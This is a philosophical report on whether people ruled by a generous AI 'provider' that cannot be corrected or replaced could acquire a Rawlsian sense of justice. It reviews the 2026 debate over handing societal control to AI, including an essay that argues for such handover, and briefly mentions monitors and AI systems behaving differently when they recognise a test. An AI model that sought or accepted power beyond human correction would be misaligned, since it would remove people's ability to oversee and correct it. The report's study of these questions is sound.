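# Whether people under benevolent AI rule could develop a sense of justice in Rawls's meaning

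## The question and the ideas it rests on

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls set out what a just society would be and why its members would want to keep it just. Part of his explanation is that people who grow up under just institutions come to care about justice for its own sake, which in turn helps sustain those institutions. Rawls had in mind citizens who vote and can stand for office. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence now expect a different kind of good government, in which very capable AI makes the important decisions and ordinary people cannot reverse them. Could people who lived under such a government acquire a sense of justice in Rawls's meaning? No study has tested this directly, so any answer has to rely on argument and on evidence from related cases.

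### The standard case

The question concerns a society under a single ruler, the provider, whose power comes from its control of advanced AI. The provider is competent and generous. It pays everyone the same ample income, and it publishes its rules and follows them. People worship, speak, marry and move house as they like, and the provider does not imprison anyone arbitrarily. But they cannot hold the provider accountable for its decisions, correct it, or replace it. They can complain, and the provider may well listen, but it is free to ignore them.

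This report calls this the standard case. It is deliberately favorable to the ruler. If people there failed to develop a sense of justice, cruelty, poverty or secret laws could not be the cause, and we would suspect the lack of accountability.

The provider might be a group of people whose AI systems carry out their orders, or an AI with no human being above it. If a group rules, its members hold all the political power and their neighbours hold none, so the subjects have other human beings to resent and to thank. If an AI rules, all human beings are politically equal, because none of them has any political power. It is also harder to tell whether an AI means well by anyone, or has intentions at all, and Rawls's account of moral growth depends heavily on people seeing that others intend their good.

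Even if everyone in the standard case obeys, that reveals little, because people can keep the same rule for different reasons. Suppose the provider rations water in a dry summer, and a gardener discovers an unmetered tap. A gardener who obeys from prudence, to avoid a fine, now has no reason to leave the tap alone. A gardener who obeys from devotion leaves it alone because the provider has been good to everyone and using the tap would be a poor way to repay it. But the devoted gardener would also go along with the provider if it cut off a single street for no good reason. A gardener who acts from allegiance to principles leaves the tap alone because the neighbours have an equal claim to the water, and would object to the cutoff for the same reason.

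Most people would presumably have a mixture of these motives. The question is which of them would form under the provider's rule, and which would last. An outside observer would find it hard to tell, because calm streets and full reservoirs are compatible with all three. The motives would lead to different behavior only when something went wrong, such as a broken meter or a bad order.

### Rawls's basic ideas

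Rawls's subject was the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions distribute fundamental rights and duties and divide the gains from cooperation. He counted the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements among these institutions. He began with the basic structure because it affects people from birth and shapes what they can hope to become. The provider's monopoly on final decisions is therefore part of the basic structure, as is the equal income.

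Rawls proposed a thought experiment, the original position, to find principles for the basic structure. In it, people who are equals in the discussion choose, behind a "veil of ignorance", the principles they will all live under. None of them knows their own class, talents, idea of a good life or psychological leanings, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own case. Without the veil, someone who knew they were rich might argue that taxes for welfare are unjust, and someone who knew they were poor would probably argue the opposite.

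Rawls thought that people in this position would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone else can also have. These include freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and assembly, personal property, protection from arbitrary arrest, and political liberty, meaning the right to vote and hold public office. The second principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, the worst off in particular, and attach to positions open to all. The first principle comes before the second. This priority of liberty means that a society may not trade basic liberties for wealth except in extenuating circumstances. One of Rawls's examples is close to the standard case. He imagines people who seem willing to give up certain political rights for large economic returns, an exchange his principles rule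 out.

By Rawls's standard, the provider's society is unjust, even if it is pleasant to live in. It honours most of the liberties on his list and leaves nobody poor, but it withholds political liberty and closes the highest office to everyone. Its subjects could therefore develop allegiance to different principles. A subject might become attached to the provider's published rules as fair terms among neighbours. A subject might also become attached to Rawls's two principles in full, and would then have to conclude that nobody should hold the provider's position. A sense of justice could therefore make a subject discontented with the provider.

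A society is well-ordered, in Rawls's term, when it advances its members' good and a public conception of justice effectively regulates it. In such a society, everyone accepts the same principles and knows that the others accept them, and people generally know that the basic institutions satisfy those principles. Rawls noted that this publicity requirement excludes Plato's "noble lie", a founding myth that rulers tell the people to keep the city united. A provider that governed kindly through soothing falsehoods would not meet the requirement, so the standard case includes published rules.

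The sense of justice is a settled and normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice for their own sake. "Normally effective" is the demanding part of the definition, because it requires the desire to overcome temptation most of the time. Rawls contrasted the sense of justice with a view that some readers attribute to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, that people only ever pursue their own interests. If that were true, the best a lawmaker could do would be to arrange incentives so that selfish people behaved well. People might then comply perfectly without having any sense of justice.

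Rawls thought that people develop a sense of justice in three stages. They first obey their parents, then become loyal to their associates, and finally give their allegiance to principles of justice. But he described this development only for a well-ordered society that realises his two principles, and he said that he was concerned "solely with this special case". The standard case falls outside it, so we can't assume that his account of moral psychology would hold there, although it might.

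Rawls needed the psychology because he wanted a just society to be stable. On his account, a system is in equilibrium when its state will persist indefinitely unless an outside force disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a departure from it triggers forces within the system that tend to restore it, and unstable if a departure triggers still larger changes. For Rawls, the institutions may change a good deal, but they and people's conduct must tend to become just again after a disturbance. A long-lasting regime that gradually became unjust would not be stable in his sense.

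Cooperation can break down in two ways. People may take more than their share while everyone else does their part, or they may be willing to do their part but hold back because they expect others to cheat. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, relied on a sovereign whose power everyone believes in. Fear of the sovereign deters people from cheating, and knowing this reassures those who are willing to cooperate. Rawls saw this sovereign as a device added to a system of cooperation that would be unstable without it. He thought that friendship, mutual trust and the public knowledge that nearly everyone has an effective sense of justice could provide the same stability from within. Such a society is inherently stable because its members' own moral feelings lead them to correct departures from justice. Rawls expected the forces that stabilize it to grow over time, up to some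 limit, because trust and the sense of justice strengthen each other.

A provider with advanced AI would make an effective Hobbesian sovereign. With enough sensors, it could deter cheats and reassure the honest, even if its subjects had no moral feelings. But it could not police its own conduct in this way. If it began to act unjustly, the correction would have to come from its own character or from the people it rules, who have no way to compel it. They might still feel the indignation, or the guilt at going along, that would move citizens elsewhere to act. The difficult questions are whether such feelings would arise at all and whether they would survive generations of disuse. A further question is whether people in that position would be better off having them. Rawls called the match between acting justly and a person's own good "congruence".

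### The debate over handing decisions to AI

The standard case is a simplified version of a scenario that people in the AI industry now discuss seriously, usually as "handover" or "handoff". The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a common optimistic picture in which a godlike AI directs civilisation and human beings live on as its "comfortably maintained inhabitants". Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. In October 2026, the OpenAI executive Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that the industry has largely accepted AI taking growing control of governments and companies because people think it inevitable, and he urged the audience to reject that consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz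 (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also considers handover a bad solution, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in detail for handing power to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that humans in charge of a vast future would probably commit moral errors on a vast scale. He thinks handoff should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should also be good at moral philosophy, hold coherent preferences, remain willing to revise their values, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. If handoff comes early,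 he would ideally keep a legal route for humans to take power back, a safeguard that the standard case does not allow.

The essay considers the worry that even a benevolent dictator is objectionable. One reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that the value of democratic participation may lie only in the decisions it produces. Voters already delegate to representatives, and few people object that children cannot vote. On this view, a human veto over a wiser AI would be like a beginner's veto over a chess champion's moves. The comparison with children is awkward here because, in Rawls's account, obedience to a loving authority is where moral development starts. Children grow up and get the vote, but the provider's subjects would never get it. Bentham's Bulldog weighs the quality of the decisions against the loss of a say in them, but does not ask how a lifetime without that say would affect people's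 moral motives.

A commenter on the essay at Forethought objected that states and powerful companies can rewrite an AI's whole character, so a handoff could let them capture every institution in society. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by corporations or states would presumably not be virtuous, and that if they were made virtuous, it is unclear why their decisions would be bad. The commenter replied that a company or state could make an AI virtuous to encourage a handoff and then seize control, because it could still alter the AI's mind. The commenter thought the chance of this approaches 100 per cent given enough time.

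The near-certainty depends on assuming that the yearly chance of capture doesn't fall quickly. If it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one capture within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps climbing towards 100. If safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total would never pass 2 per cent. The essay proposes some safeguards, such as requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before governments hand over power. Still, the objection shows that rule by an AI can turn into rule by the people who control it, perhaps without the subjects noticing.

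In late November 2026 the argument reached the heads of the largest AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI but had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson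 said that Amodei had often argued in public for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, which he said should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the issue with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario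 Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei complained mainly that the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The standard case is plainly government, but other cases are harder to classify. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Whether that would be a task or a government depends largely on whether people could overrule the AI systems' decisions.

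## How Rawls thinks people acquire a sense of justice

Before Rawls, philosophers had explained moral motives in two main ways. Empiricists, from David Hume to the later utilitarians, thought that people often lack a strong enough wish to do right, so parents and other authorities have to supply it through praise, blame, reward and punishment. Rationalists such as Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant thought that moral feeling develops largely on its own once people understand their place among others and can see things from another person's standpoint. Rawls tried to combine the two views by arguing that people have to acquire new motives, but do so by understanding how others treat them.

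Much of this account comes from Rousseau. In *The Sense of Justice* (1963), which contains an earlier version of it, Rawls set out to illustrate how Rousseau could be right that the sense of justice grows out of our earliest affections. In *A Theory of Justice*, he took from Rousseau's *Emile* the more specific idea that a baby likes whatever keeps it alive, but that this liking turns into love only when the child sees that someone means to do it good. Wang's *Rousseauian Heritage of Rawls's Moral Psychology* also connects the account with Rousseau's thoughts on *amour-propre*, a person's concern for their standing in other people's eyes.

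Rawls's full account runs through sections 70 to 76 of *A Theory of Justice*, on pages 405 to 441 of the revised edition.

### The morality of authority

Section 70 begins with a small child who cannot judge whether its parents' orders are good, because it knows too little and does not yet have the concept of a justification. Its morality is a collection of dos and don'ts, many of which seem arbitrary. Rawls assumes that the orders are mostly reasonable and that the family is just, an assumption that the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin questioned.

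The child follows these rules because it loves and trusts its parents, and Rawls thinks this love develops in response to theirs. The parents love the child first and show their love by looking after it, enjoying its company and encouraging its efforts. The child sees that the powerful people in its world value it for its own sake, however well or badly it performs. It becomes confident in its surroundings and tries out new abilities with its parents' support. Gradually it connects them with its successes and its sense of its own worth, and it comes to love them. A child could instead fake affection to get what it wants, but then its desires would be the same as before.

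A child who loves its parents wants to be like them and tends to judge itself as they do. If it breaks a rule, it shares their disapproval and wants to confess and make up. Rawls calls this authority guilt. The guilt is about the parents and their orders, because the child has no wider idea of right and wrong. Rawls admits that this guilt is sometimes hard to tell apart from a child's fear of punishment or dread of losing the parents' love.

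Rawls says on page 408 that for this stage to go well, the parents must love the child and deserve its admiration. They must also give clear rules suited to the child's understanding, explain them as far as the child can follow, and obey the rules that apply to parents too. He expects moral development to fail where parents give harsh, unjustified orders and back them with force.

### Adults who live by authority

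Rawls describes a child's morality of authority as temporary, but he says there is also a developed form, in which people can understand the basis of the rules. Its followers typically love and trust a person in authority, or at least accept that the person deserves the position. They think they have a duty to obey this person and leave the consequences to those in charge. They prize obedience, humility and fidelity to the people in authority. In this morality, the main vices are disobedience, self-will and temerity, and questioning an order shows distrust and a certain arrogance.

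So in the standard case, explaining the rules is not enough to take people beyond the morality of authority. A subject might know exactly why the provider rations water and still think that subjects have no role in judging the policy. They would then accept the explanation on the provider's authority, just as they accept the rules.

Rawls allows authority of this kind where a practice requires some people to be in command, as presumably happens on a ship in a storm. Even there, the principles of justice determine how far the commander's authority extends. But Rawls denies this kind of authority any general role in the basic structure. On page 409 he compares it with religious obedience and says the principle of equal liberty rules out organising the basic structure on that model.

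Rawls adds a psychological reason on page 438. When a morality of authority covers a whole society, it typically demands that people sacrifice themselves for a higher good, and it belittles individuals and smaller groups. He thought this encourages self-hatred. The warning has less force against a provider that asks for hardly any sacrifice. The objection from equal liberty applies however kind the provider is, though it will persuade only people who already accept that principle.

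### The morality of association

In section 71, Rawls describes how a growing child comes to see the family as a small association and joins other groups at school, in the neighbourhood and in games with other children. Each group has roles, and its members have an idea of what a good student or a good sport is like. Adults take on further roles at work, at home and as members of the nation. At this stage a person understands rules as part of a scheme that gives different people different things to do, rather than as separate orders.

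Taking other people's points of view into account requires some skill. A person has to grasp that others see things differently and want different things, work out their views and wants from their words, actions and faces, and then adjust their own behavior. Young children find this hard, which Rawls thinks helps explain why they largely ignore motives when they judge actions. But a swindler needs the same skills, so Rawls also has to explain why people who understand one another would care about one another.

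Rawls's explanation is that people respond to good faith. Suppose a group has rules that everyone knows are just. A newcomer sees that the existing members do their part and intend to. Since the arrangement benefits everyone, the newcomer takes this as good will and responds with friendliness and trust. The newcomer also admires some members and wants to be like them. As newcomers start doing their part, they give the others the same reason to trust them.

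Once these ties exist, someone who fails to do their part feels association guilt, which is guilt at having let down particular people. They want to repair the harm, admit they were unfair and apologise. They accept that a penalty would be proper, and they find it harder to be angry with others who do the same thing. Rawls says that if someone never felt any of this, their friendliness would be insincere.

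The most demanding role at this stage is that of the citizen. On page 413 Rawls says that everyone, not only people in public life, is meant to have views about the common good. A good citizen must therefore understand the principles of justice, but may still act on them mostly out of friendship and a wish for approval.

### The morality of principles

Section 72 explains how someone who wanted to be a good sport comes to want to be a just person. Citizens who follow politics, and people who hold office, constantly have to interpret the principles of justice and balance competing claims, an experience that the standard case would restrict. In time they master the principles and see how everyone gains from them. When they realise that institutions built on these principles have been good for them and for the people they care about, they begin to want to act on the principles.

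Rawls says people first feel guilt in the strict sense at this stage. They explain it by a principle they have broken, and they can feel it towards someone they have never met. No citizen can be friends with every other citizen, so a large society needs a shared allegiance to justice to unite them. Cheating a friend is still worse than cheating a stranger, and Rawls thinks it is right that we feel guiltier about it. People with a sense of justice also become willing to help set up just institutions and reform faulty ones, including institutions that have never benefited them.

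On pages 416 to 419, Rawls explains how people can come to care about principles of justice. These principles serve human interests when people's claims conflict, unlike a pointless rule that nobody would care about, such as one against looking up at the sky on Tuesdays. Someone who loves several people, for example, needs principles of justice when those people want incompatible things. Rawls also rejects the view that the best moral motive is a desire to do right that has no further description, because he thinks such a desire would be as arbitrary as preferring tea to coffee. The person he has in mind wants to live with others on terms that all of them could recognise as fair. Wanting this "for its own sake" means that the desire doesn't depend on who approves or on what the person gets out of it, though it still involves regard for other people.

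### The three laws and their conditions

On pages 429 and 430 Rawls restates all this as three psychological laws. He means tendencies that operate when other things are equal.

| | Just institutions | Public knowledge of their justice | Evident intention | Recognised benefit | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First law | The family is just | Not required | The parents love the child and show it by caring for its good | The child recognises their love for it | Love for the parents |
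| Second law | The social arrangement is just | Everyone knows that it is just | Associates do their duties and live up to their roles, and clearly mean to | Not in the law itself, but Rawls explains that members know they all benefit | Friendly feeling and trust towards associates |
| Third law | Society's institutions are just | Everyone knows that they are just | Not in the law itself, but it depends on the attachments formed under the other two | The person recognises that they and the people they care for benefit | The corresponding sense of justice |

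The second law applies to people who have already formed attachments under the first, and the third applies to people who have formed attachments under the first two.

Rawls thought it striking that his laws refer to justice, since many social scientists would rather leave it out. They might propose, for example, that the more someone in authority leads and uses their powers, the more their subordinates respect them. Rawls replied that such a law could apply only in a very limited range of cases, because people regard a leader differently depending on whether they think the whole arrangement is just and serves their legitimate interests. Under his laws, competent leadership and generous benefits would not be enough to produce a sense of justice.

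In the third law, people acquire the "corresponding" sense of justice, the one that goes with the institutions they live under. A society organised around a different conception of justice would therefore have its own versions of the laws. Rawls imagines a utilitarian society in which everyone knows that their institutions aim at the largest total of well-being, and that some people have lost out so that others could gain more. Under the utilitarian version of the second law, the losers should develop friendly feelings towards the winners for keeping to the scheme. Rawls thinks this would be surprising, since nobody has done the losers a good turn that they could return. On his account, then, how attached people become to the system they grow up in depends partly on what it offers them.

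### Why these attachments are not bargains

All three laws rest on reciprocity, the tendency to answer in kind. Rawls distinguishes this from trade by separating two kinds of desire. A traveller who hears that one road is the best way to a town will want to take it, but only as a means, and will drop the desire on learning of a better road. People often acquire desires like this as they learn more. The three laws describe how people acquire new final ends, things they want for their own sake. The benefits someone has received help explain how they came to care about a friend, or about justice, but once they care, they have a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own advantage.

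The laws also concern how people respond to someone who evidently means well, so they are not just principles of training by reward. A baby may cling to a blanket that keeps it warm, but the blanket does not mean the baby well. Rawls calls this response to good intentions a deep psychological fact. If people answered love with hate, or disliked those who treated them fairly, their communities would soon break down. In section 76 he conjectures that natural selection produced the tendency, citing the biologist Robert Trivers's work on reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others that are likely to return the help. He does not use this conjecture to justify his principles.

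The laws also strengthen one another. Parents who have a firm sense of justice and are confident of their own worth are more likely to care for their children openly. Children who grow up with that care find it easier to make friends and trust people. Stronger friendships give them more reason to value the institutions that benefit their friends, so their sense of justice grows. They then do their part more reliably, others notice, and trust increases again. Rawls expected this process to make a well-ordered society more stable over time. It could presumably run in reverse if people stopped seeing good will in one another.

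On page 436 Rawls names three elements that make the resulting sense of justice strong. The first is unconditional care for people's good, which involves more than warmth. His two principles assure each person that society will not override their basic claims to produce a larger total benefit for others, and he thinks this assurance supports people's self-respect and makes them readier to respond in kind. The second is a clear awareness of the reasons for moral rules, which people can gain through explanation and instruction. The third is seeing that those who follow the rules really accept them and lead lives that others admire, because this makes being just look attractive.

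### Allegiance to principles and devotion to a ruler

In section 74 Rawls concedes that real and apparent friendship can look the same for a while, but he thinks the difference usually shows over time. Something similar is true of allegiance to principles and devotion to a ruler. Rawls offers no test for telling allegiance from devotion, but his account suggests four signs of the difference.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses people who comply with principles of justice only while it suits them. On its reading of Rawls, their compliance is inadequate because it would break down if political circumstances changed, not because they feel too little. The devoted subject does not calculate in this way and may feel as deeply as anyone, but we can still ask which changes in political circumstances the devotion would survive.

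One sign of a sense of justice is how people explain their guilt. In section 73 Rawls argues that moral feelings differ in how people explain them, not in how they feel physically. He describes someone raised in a strict religious sect who no longer believes that going to the theatre is wrong but still feels uneasy there. Rawls denies that this is proper guilt, because the person isn't about to apologise to anyone or give up plays. A subject who breaks one of the provider's rules might feel the same unease without thinking that anyone has been wronged. If a gardener devoted to the provider gave in and used the unmetered tap, they would explain their guilt by the provider's kindness. A gardener with a sense of justice would explain it by the neighbours' claim to the water.

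People can explain their guilt by citing the neighbours' claim without having read Rawls. *Artificial Persons* points out that Rawls expects citizens to learn the relevant ideas as part of their education and does not require a deep philosophical understanding. But people can also learn to give this explanation without having a sense of justice, particularly if the provider runs the schools, so it is weak evidence without the other marks.

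Devotion is easier to tell from a sense of justice when the ruler makes a mistake. If it cuts off supplies to a single street for no good reason, devoted subjects will go along with it, probably assuming that there is a hidden reason or that it is not their place to judge. A subject with a sense of justice would be indignant for the people on that street but might still obey, perhaps to avoid making things worse, so obedience alone doesn't show which motive is at work. But such a subject could not hold the ruler solely responsible. Rawls says on page 455 that people who go along with unjust commands cannot, in general, put all the blame on those above them.

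A third mark is how people treat strangers, since guilt in the strict sense does not depend on any tie to the person wronged. If travellers arrive from outside the provider's territory during the drought, and none of its rules mention them, people who care about fair terms have a reason to ask what the travellers are owed, while devoted subjects will ask what the provider would want. Both groups may share their water if the provider is known to love all humanity, so the difference is clearest where the provider is indifferent or has given no sign of its wishes. The same test applies to the neighbours' loyalty to one another, since someone who is scrupulously fair on their own street but sees nothing wrong with cheating people from elsewhere has probably not got beyond the morality of association.

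The last mark is what people do if the ruler leaves. Rawls says on page 416 that once people accept a morality of principles, their moral attitudes no longer depend only on the well-being and approval of particular people and groups. Devoted subjects who lose their provider lose their main reason for keeping its rules. They might transfer their devotion to whoever takes over, or keep the old rules in memory of the ruler. People with a sense of justice would try to keep the fair parts of the arrangement and mend the rest. They might hold back for a time for fear that others would cheat without an enforcer, and this would not count against them. Their sense of justice would show in whether they try to set up fair terms again and in the reasons they give for the terms they propose.

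### How far to trust the account

Rawls offers the account only for a well-ordered society. He calls its psychological questions "rather speculative" and, on page 441, describes his own theory as primitive. Martinez Cerutti, in *Estabilidad social y desarrollo moral*, reads the stages as a conceptual reconstruction of what citizens would need to develop a lasting motive to cooperate, not as empirical laws. That fits Rawls's remark that the stages follow the structure of what people have to learn. But on page 404 he says that he wants the account to be true and to agree with existing knowledge. His argument for stability depends on real people developing the motives he describes, so evidence about how people actually develop counts for or against him. Hetherington (2012), in *The Roles of Moral Psychology in the Philosophy of John Rawls*, concludes that by Rawls's own criteria the theory still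 needs a great deal of psychological and sociological investigation.

Rawls drew on the stage theories of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, and some of this psychology has been controversial. In *Rawls's Neglected Childhood*, Brennan and Noggle (1999) reply that he doesn't need the disputed parts, only the claims that children normally develop a morality of cooperation and that the sense of justice grows out of it. They add that Rawls stood by his account in his later book *Political Liberalism*. If they are right, the sense of justice depends mostly on the second stage, and relations between equals matter more to its development than relations with a benevolent superior.

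Aguayo Westwood (2020), in *The role of the sense of justice in Rawls' theory*, questions whether authority guilt is guilt at all. Rawls holds that a moral feeling requires an explanation in moral terms, but he says that small children don't have the concepts to give one. He partly concedes the point by reserving guilt in the strict sense for the third stage. He could add that the child's wish to confess and be reconciled already distinguishes the feeling from simple fear. That seems enough for his purposes, because he only needs later guilt to be able to grow out of the early feeling.

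Aguayo Westwood also suspects that Rawls's argument is circular. Rawls's justification of his principles assumes people with a sense of justice, yet his third law says people acquire that sense by living under institutions that satisfy those principles. The article's answer is that the original position is meant to justify the principles, while the psychology is meant to check that a society built on them would last. Rawls also distinguishes the capacity for a sense of justice, which he thinks nearly everyone has, from the developed sentiment. This helps because the justification can assume the capacity while the third law explains how it develops.

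*Difficulties in nurturing a sense of justice* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Rawls shows how one person would acquire a sense of justice in a society where everyone else already has one, which largely presupposes what he was supposed to explain. In his defence, he was asking whether a just society would last once it existed, so it is fair to start with newcomers who learn from their elders. But this does not explain how a whole population could develop a sense of justice together. The paper finds a more plausible account in lesser-known parts of Rawls's work, where institutions enable everyone to nurture each person's sense of justice. It concludes that economic institutions need to become broadly democratic.

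In the standard case, whether people could develop a sense of justice might depend on who the provider's first subjects were. If they had grown up in a reasonably just democracy, they could bring a sense of justice with them, and their children could learn it from them. Rawls's account would not explain how subjects who had never had a sense of justice could begin to acquire one.

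## Whether Rawls's three laws would work on people ruled by a generous provider

Anna, a hypothetical citizen, grows up in the standard case about forty years after the provider took power. Her grandparents voted when they were young, but her parents have never known another government, and nobody has ever treated the family badly. On Rawls's account, she will acquire a sense of justice if she comes to love her parents, then to trust her associates, and finally to care about the principles behind the institutions that have benefited them all.

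### Anna's childhood

If Rawls's first law holds anywhere, it should hold for people ruled by a generous provider. The law requires a just family and parents who show the child that they love her. The provider doesn't interfere with either, and it probably helps. Anna's parents don't worry about the rent or work night shifts, so they have more time to play with her and praise her first attempts at things.

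Anna's parents can teach her less by example. Rawls thinks parents should practise the morality they teach, partly so that the child learns how to apply it in particular cases. Anna's parents can do this for sharing, honesty and keeping promises, but in public matters they can only show her how to wait for the provider's decision and perhaps complain about it. When she asks why the river path has closed, they can read her the provider's reasons, but she will never see them vote to reopen it. She learns from them how fair people treat one another, but also that some questions are for someone else to settle.

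Anna's parents may not have much of a sense of justice themselves. If they did not keep the one her grandparents brought from the old democracy, Anna has nobody to learn it from, which is the gap that *Difficulties in nurturing a sense of justice* found in Rawls's account.

More would change if AI did much of the caring for children. Rawls allowed that other arrangements might be better than the family, and thought he could adjust his account to fit them. But he insisted on love, because he held that a child comes to love its parents "only if they manifestly first love him". An AI nurse could show a child many of the outward signs of love. It would never be tired or short-tempered, and it could welcome a clumsy drawing as warmly as a good one.

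It is harder to say whether the nurse would love Anna. In section 74, Rawls describes love as a family of dispositions. Someone who loves another person fears for them in danger and tries to help, enjoys their company, grieves when they die, and is indignant at anyone who treats them unjustly. An AI might reliably pull Anna out of the road without feeling fear. Rawls words the first law so that the parents must really love the child. But the steps by which he thinks the child's love develops all depend on what the child recognises, so a small child who could not tell whether the love was real would presumably go through them anyway. Trouble might come later, if Anna decided at fifteen that nobody had been there to love her. Rawls's account doesn't settle whether she would feel cheated or keep her affection and change her idea of what love is.

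It also matters who controls the nurse. If the provider does, Anna first loves her ruler, or her ruler's agent, and first learns to share the ruler's disapproval. Parents normally give up their authority as a child grows, and Rawls counts their pleasure in this among the signs of love, but the provider never gives up its authority. Anna could reach adulthood without leaving the morality of authority, because the provider that brought her up would still be giving her orders. Human parents, or AI carers that the provider did not control, would give her someone to love who did not also rule her.

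### Friends and neighbours

At sixteen, Anna joins a rowing club with four boats and thirty members. They take turns on the water, and whoever goes out last washes the boats and locks up. The members wrote these rules, and they can change them or replace the captain. Every condition of the second law can hold within the club. Everyone knows the rota is fair, and someone who stays behind on a cold evening to wash a boat plainly means to do their share. Anna comes to like and trust these people, and she feels bad when she skips her turn.

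Great abundance could weaken this process. In a passage that *Artificial Persons* quotes at length, Rawls says that justice has a point only in what he calls the circumstances of justice. People must be similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest, and goods must be scarce, though not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. If the provider gave each member a boat and a robot to clean it, the members would have no burdens to share and no way to show that they meant to share them. But an ample income does not remove all scarcity. Anna and her friends still have to divide the best hours on the river, and they still run short of water in a dry summer.

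Thorough enforcement is a bigger problem. The second law depends on people seeing one another's intentions, which they can't do when a rule is perfectly policed. If every tap has a meter and every breach brings a fine, Anna cannot tell whether her neighbour keeps to the water ration out of fairness or to avoid the fine, and her neighbour cannot tell about her. A provider that wanted its subjects to trust one another would have to leave some rules unpoliced and tolerate some cheating.

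Even a good club is a small part of society. In the most demanding form of Rawls's morality of association, all the members of society see one another as equals and friends in a common scheme (p. 413). Anna could perhaps see her neighbours this way, especially if an AI rules and no human has power over another. But she will never have the role of citizen, through which Rawls expects people to learn the principles that govern the whole scheme.

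### The provider as an associate

Anna might also come to trust the provider to do its part, since it pays everyone on time and follows its published rules. If the provider is a group of people, it certainly has intentions, and years of steady conduct might make them evident. If it is an AI, we first have to ask whether it could act from principles of justice or only in accordance with them.

*Artificial Persons* argues that an AI without feelings could in principle act from principles of justice, as long as it would follow them in every political situation it might meet, even when breaking them would serve its interests. This disposition might come from training, from a written constitution that sets the system's goals, or from a monitor that intercepts any proposed action that breaks the rules.

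The paper adds that researchers could test an AI's commitment in ways they cannot test a person's. They could place the same system in a simulated democracy, first in the majority and then in the minority, and see whether it treats others consistently. They might also examine its internal workings to see whether the principles influence its decisions. *Artificial Persons* notes that a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently, but sets this complication aside. It judges that today's systems fall short in any case, because they can analyse moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" in what they do.

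Robust compliance is probably not enough for the second law, though. If a provider regularly proposed to cheat people and a separate filter stopped it every time, the whole system would be dependable, but Anna would have no reason to take its conduct as good will towards her. *Artificial Persons* is about what would make an AI a person in the political sense, not what would make people fond of it. For the second law, the provider would also have to mean well by its subjects, and they would have to be able to see this.

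Anna has only seen how the provider acts while it holds all the power, and she cannot put it in a minority to see how it would act then. In one way, her evidence is still better than a voter's. An elected leader may treat people well to win the next election, but the provider would lose nothing if Anna and all her neighbours hated it, so its generosity is hard to explain as a strategy.

This reasoning works only once the provider has stopped needing people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats humans and AI as parties to a bargain and borrows a point from the theory of conflict, that if one party is gaining power, the other has no good reason to believe its promise to keep to the present terms later. Anna's grandparents could have learned little from the provider's good behavior while it still relied on human engineers, but Anna could learn a good deal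 from decades of the same behavior after that reliance ended.

A person under benevolent AI rule may still be unable to judge much of what the AI does. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable mental abilities. Rost cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that they can recognise. If the gap in ability were great enough, a ruler might treat people as equals without their being able to tell.

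Rawls's second and third laws both require people to know that an arrangement is just, which is a serious difficulty when they cannot evaluate the provider's decisions. Anna can check the water ration by reading the rule and comparing her meter with her neighbours', but she cannot tell whether a forty-year flood plan favours one district. She could go by the provider's record, as the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority would allow, but Rost points out that this account applies only where people can evaluate the results independently. She would have to base her trust on the parts of the provider's conduct that are simple enough for her to follow.

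Even well-founded trust in a ruler may not amount to friendship. In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle allowed for friendship between rulers and subjects, provided the better party received more love than it gave. He thought friendship became impossible when one party stood as far above the other as a god, though he said nobody could define the exact limit. But he also thought there could be some justice, and so some friendship, between any two human beings who could share in a system of law. The provider shares a system of law with Anna in the sense that it keeps to its own published rules, although only the provider can change them. A human ruling group would probably fall within Aristotle's limit, while a vastly superior AI would probably fall outside it.

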